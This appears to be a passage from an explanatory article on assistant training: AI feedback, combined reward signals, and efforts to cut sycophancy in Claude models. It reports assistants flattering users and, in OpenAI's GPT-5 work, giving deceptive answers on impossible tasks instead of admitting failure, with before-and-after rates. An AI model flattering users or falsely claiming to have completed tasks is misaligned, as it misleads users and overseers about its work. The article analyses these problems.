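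Anthropic took the situations that most often produced sycophancy and used them to create artificial conversations about relationships for training. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* describes how Claude wrote two replies to each scenario and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's description of ideal behaviour. This is AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The method improves data coverage where the existing policy does badly, as KataGo's developers did when they added positions from known attacks to its training.

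The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic regards the wider improvement as generalisation from the relationship data, but other differences between the two models could also explain it. The test may exaggerate the gain because it used real conversations in which earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic. If many of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test would overrepresent that model's worst cases.

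Reducing one fault in a model may increase the opposite fault. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model did markedly better on sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A low sycophancy rate therefore does not show that a policy gives the right amount of encouragement.

### How developers combine rewards now

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI's 2025 description of its training lists weighted signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 with both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Verifiable rewards can supply the correctness signal for mathematics or programming, but not for a question about a friendship.

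When a company trains an assistant on a combination of rewards, preference data alone cannot determine the optimal policy. Even if the company collected enough comparisons to learn exactly what its raters prefer, the optimal policy would still depend on how much weight it gave those preferences relative to correctness or safety. Llama 2's PPO reward, for example, came from a safety model when a prompt was marked as risky or an answer's safety score was below 0.15, and from a helpfulness model otherwise. Meta chose that threshold, so the optimal policy would have depended partly on its choice, however many comparisons it collected.

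Additional rewards work best in situations close to those they cover. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% for its predecessor, o3, to 17% for the new model on impossible coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. All three tests resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI that includes other kinds of unanswerable question, success at recognising when to abstain rose only from 44% to 53%. The tests measure different things, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable, but limited data coverage would produce this contrast.

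In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The GPT-4o update is a good example of this.

Outsiders can't easily check these systems. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta turned its comparisons into a reward model for Llama 2 but finds no corresponding information in Meta's follow-up work. OpenAI has named the kinds of reward it used for GPT-4o but not their weights. The best-of-N test of convergence requires the starting model, the combined reward and the value of β, so at present only the developers can run it on their own assistants.
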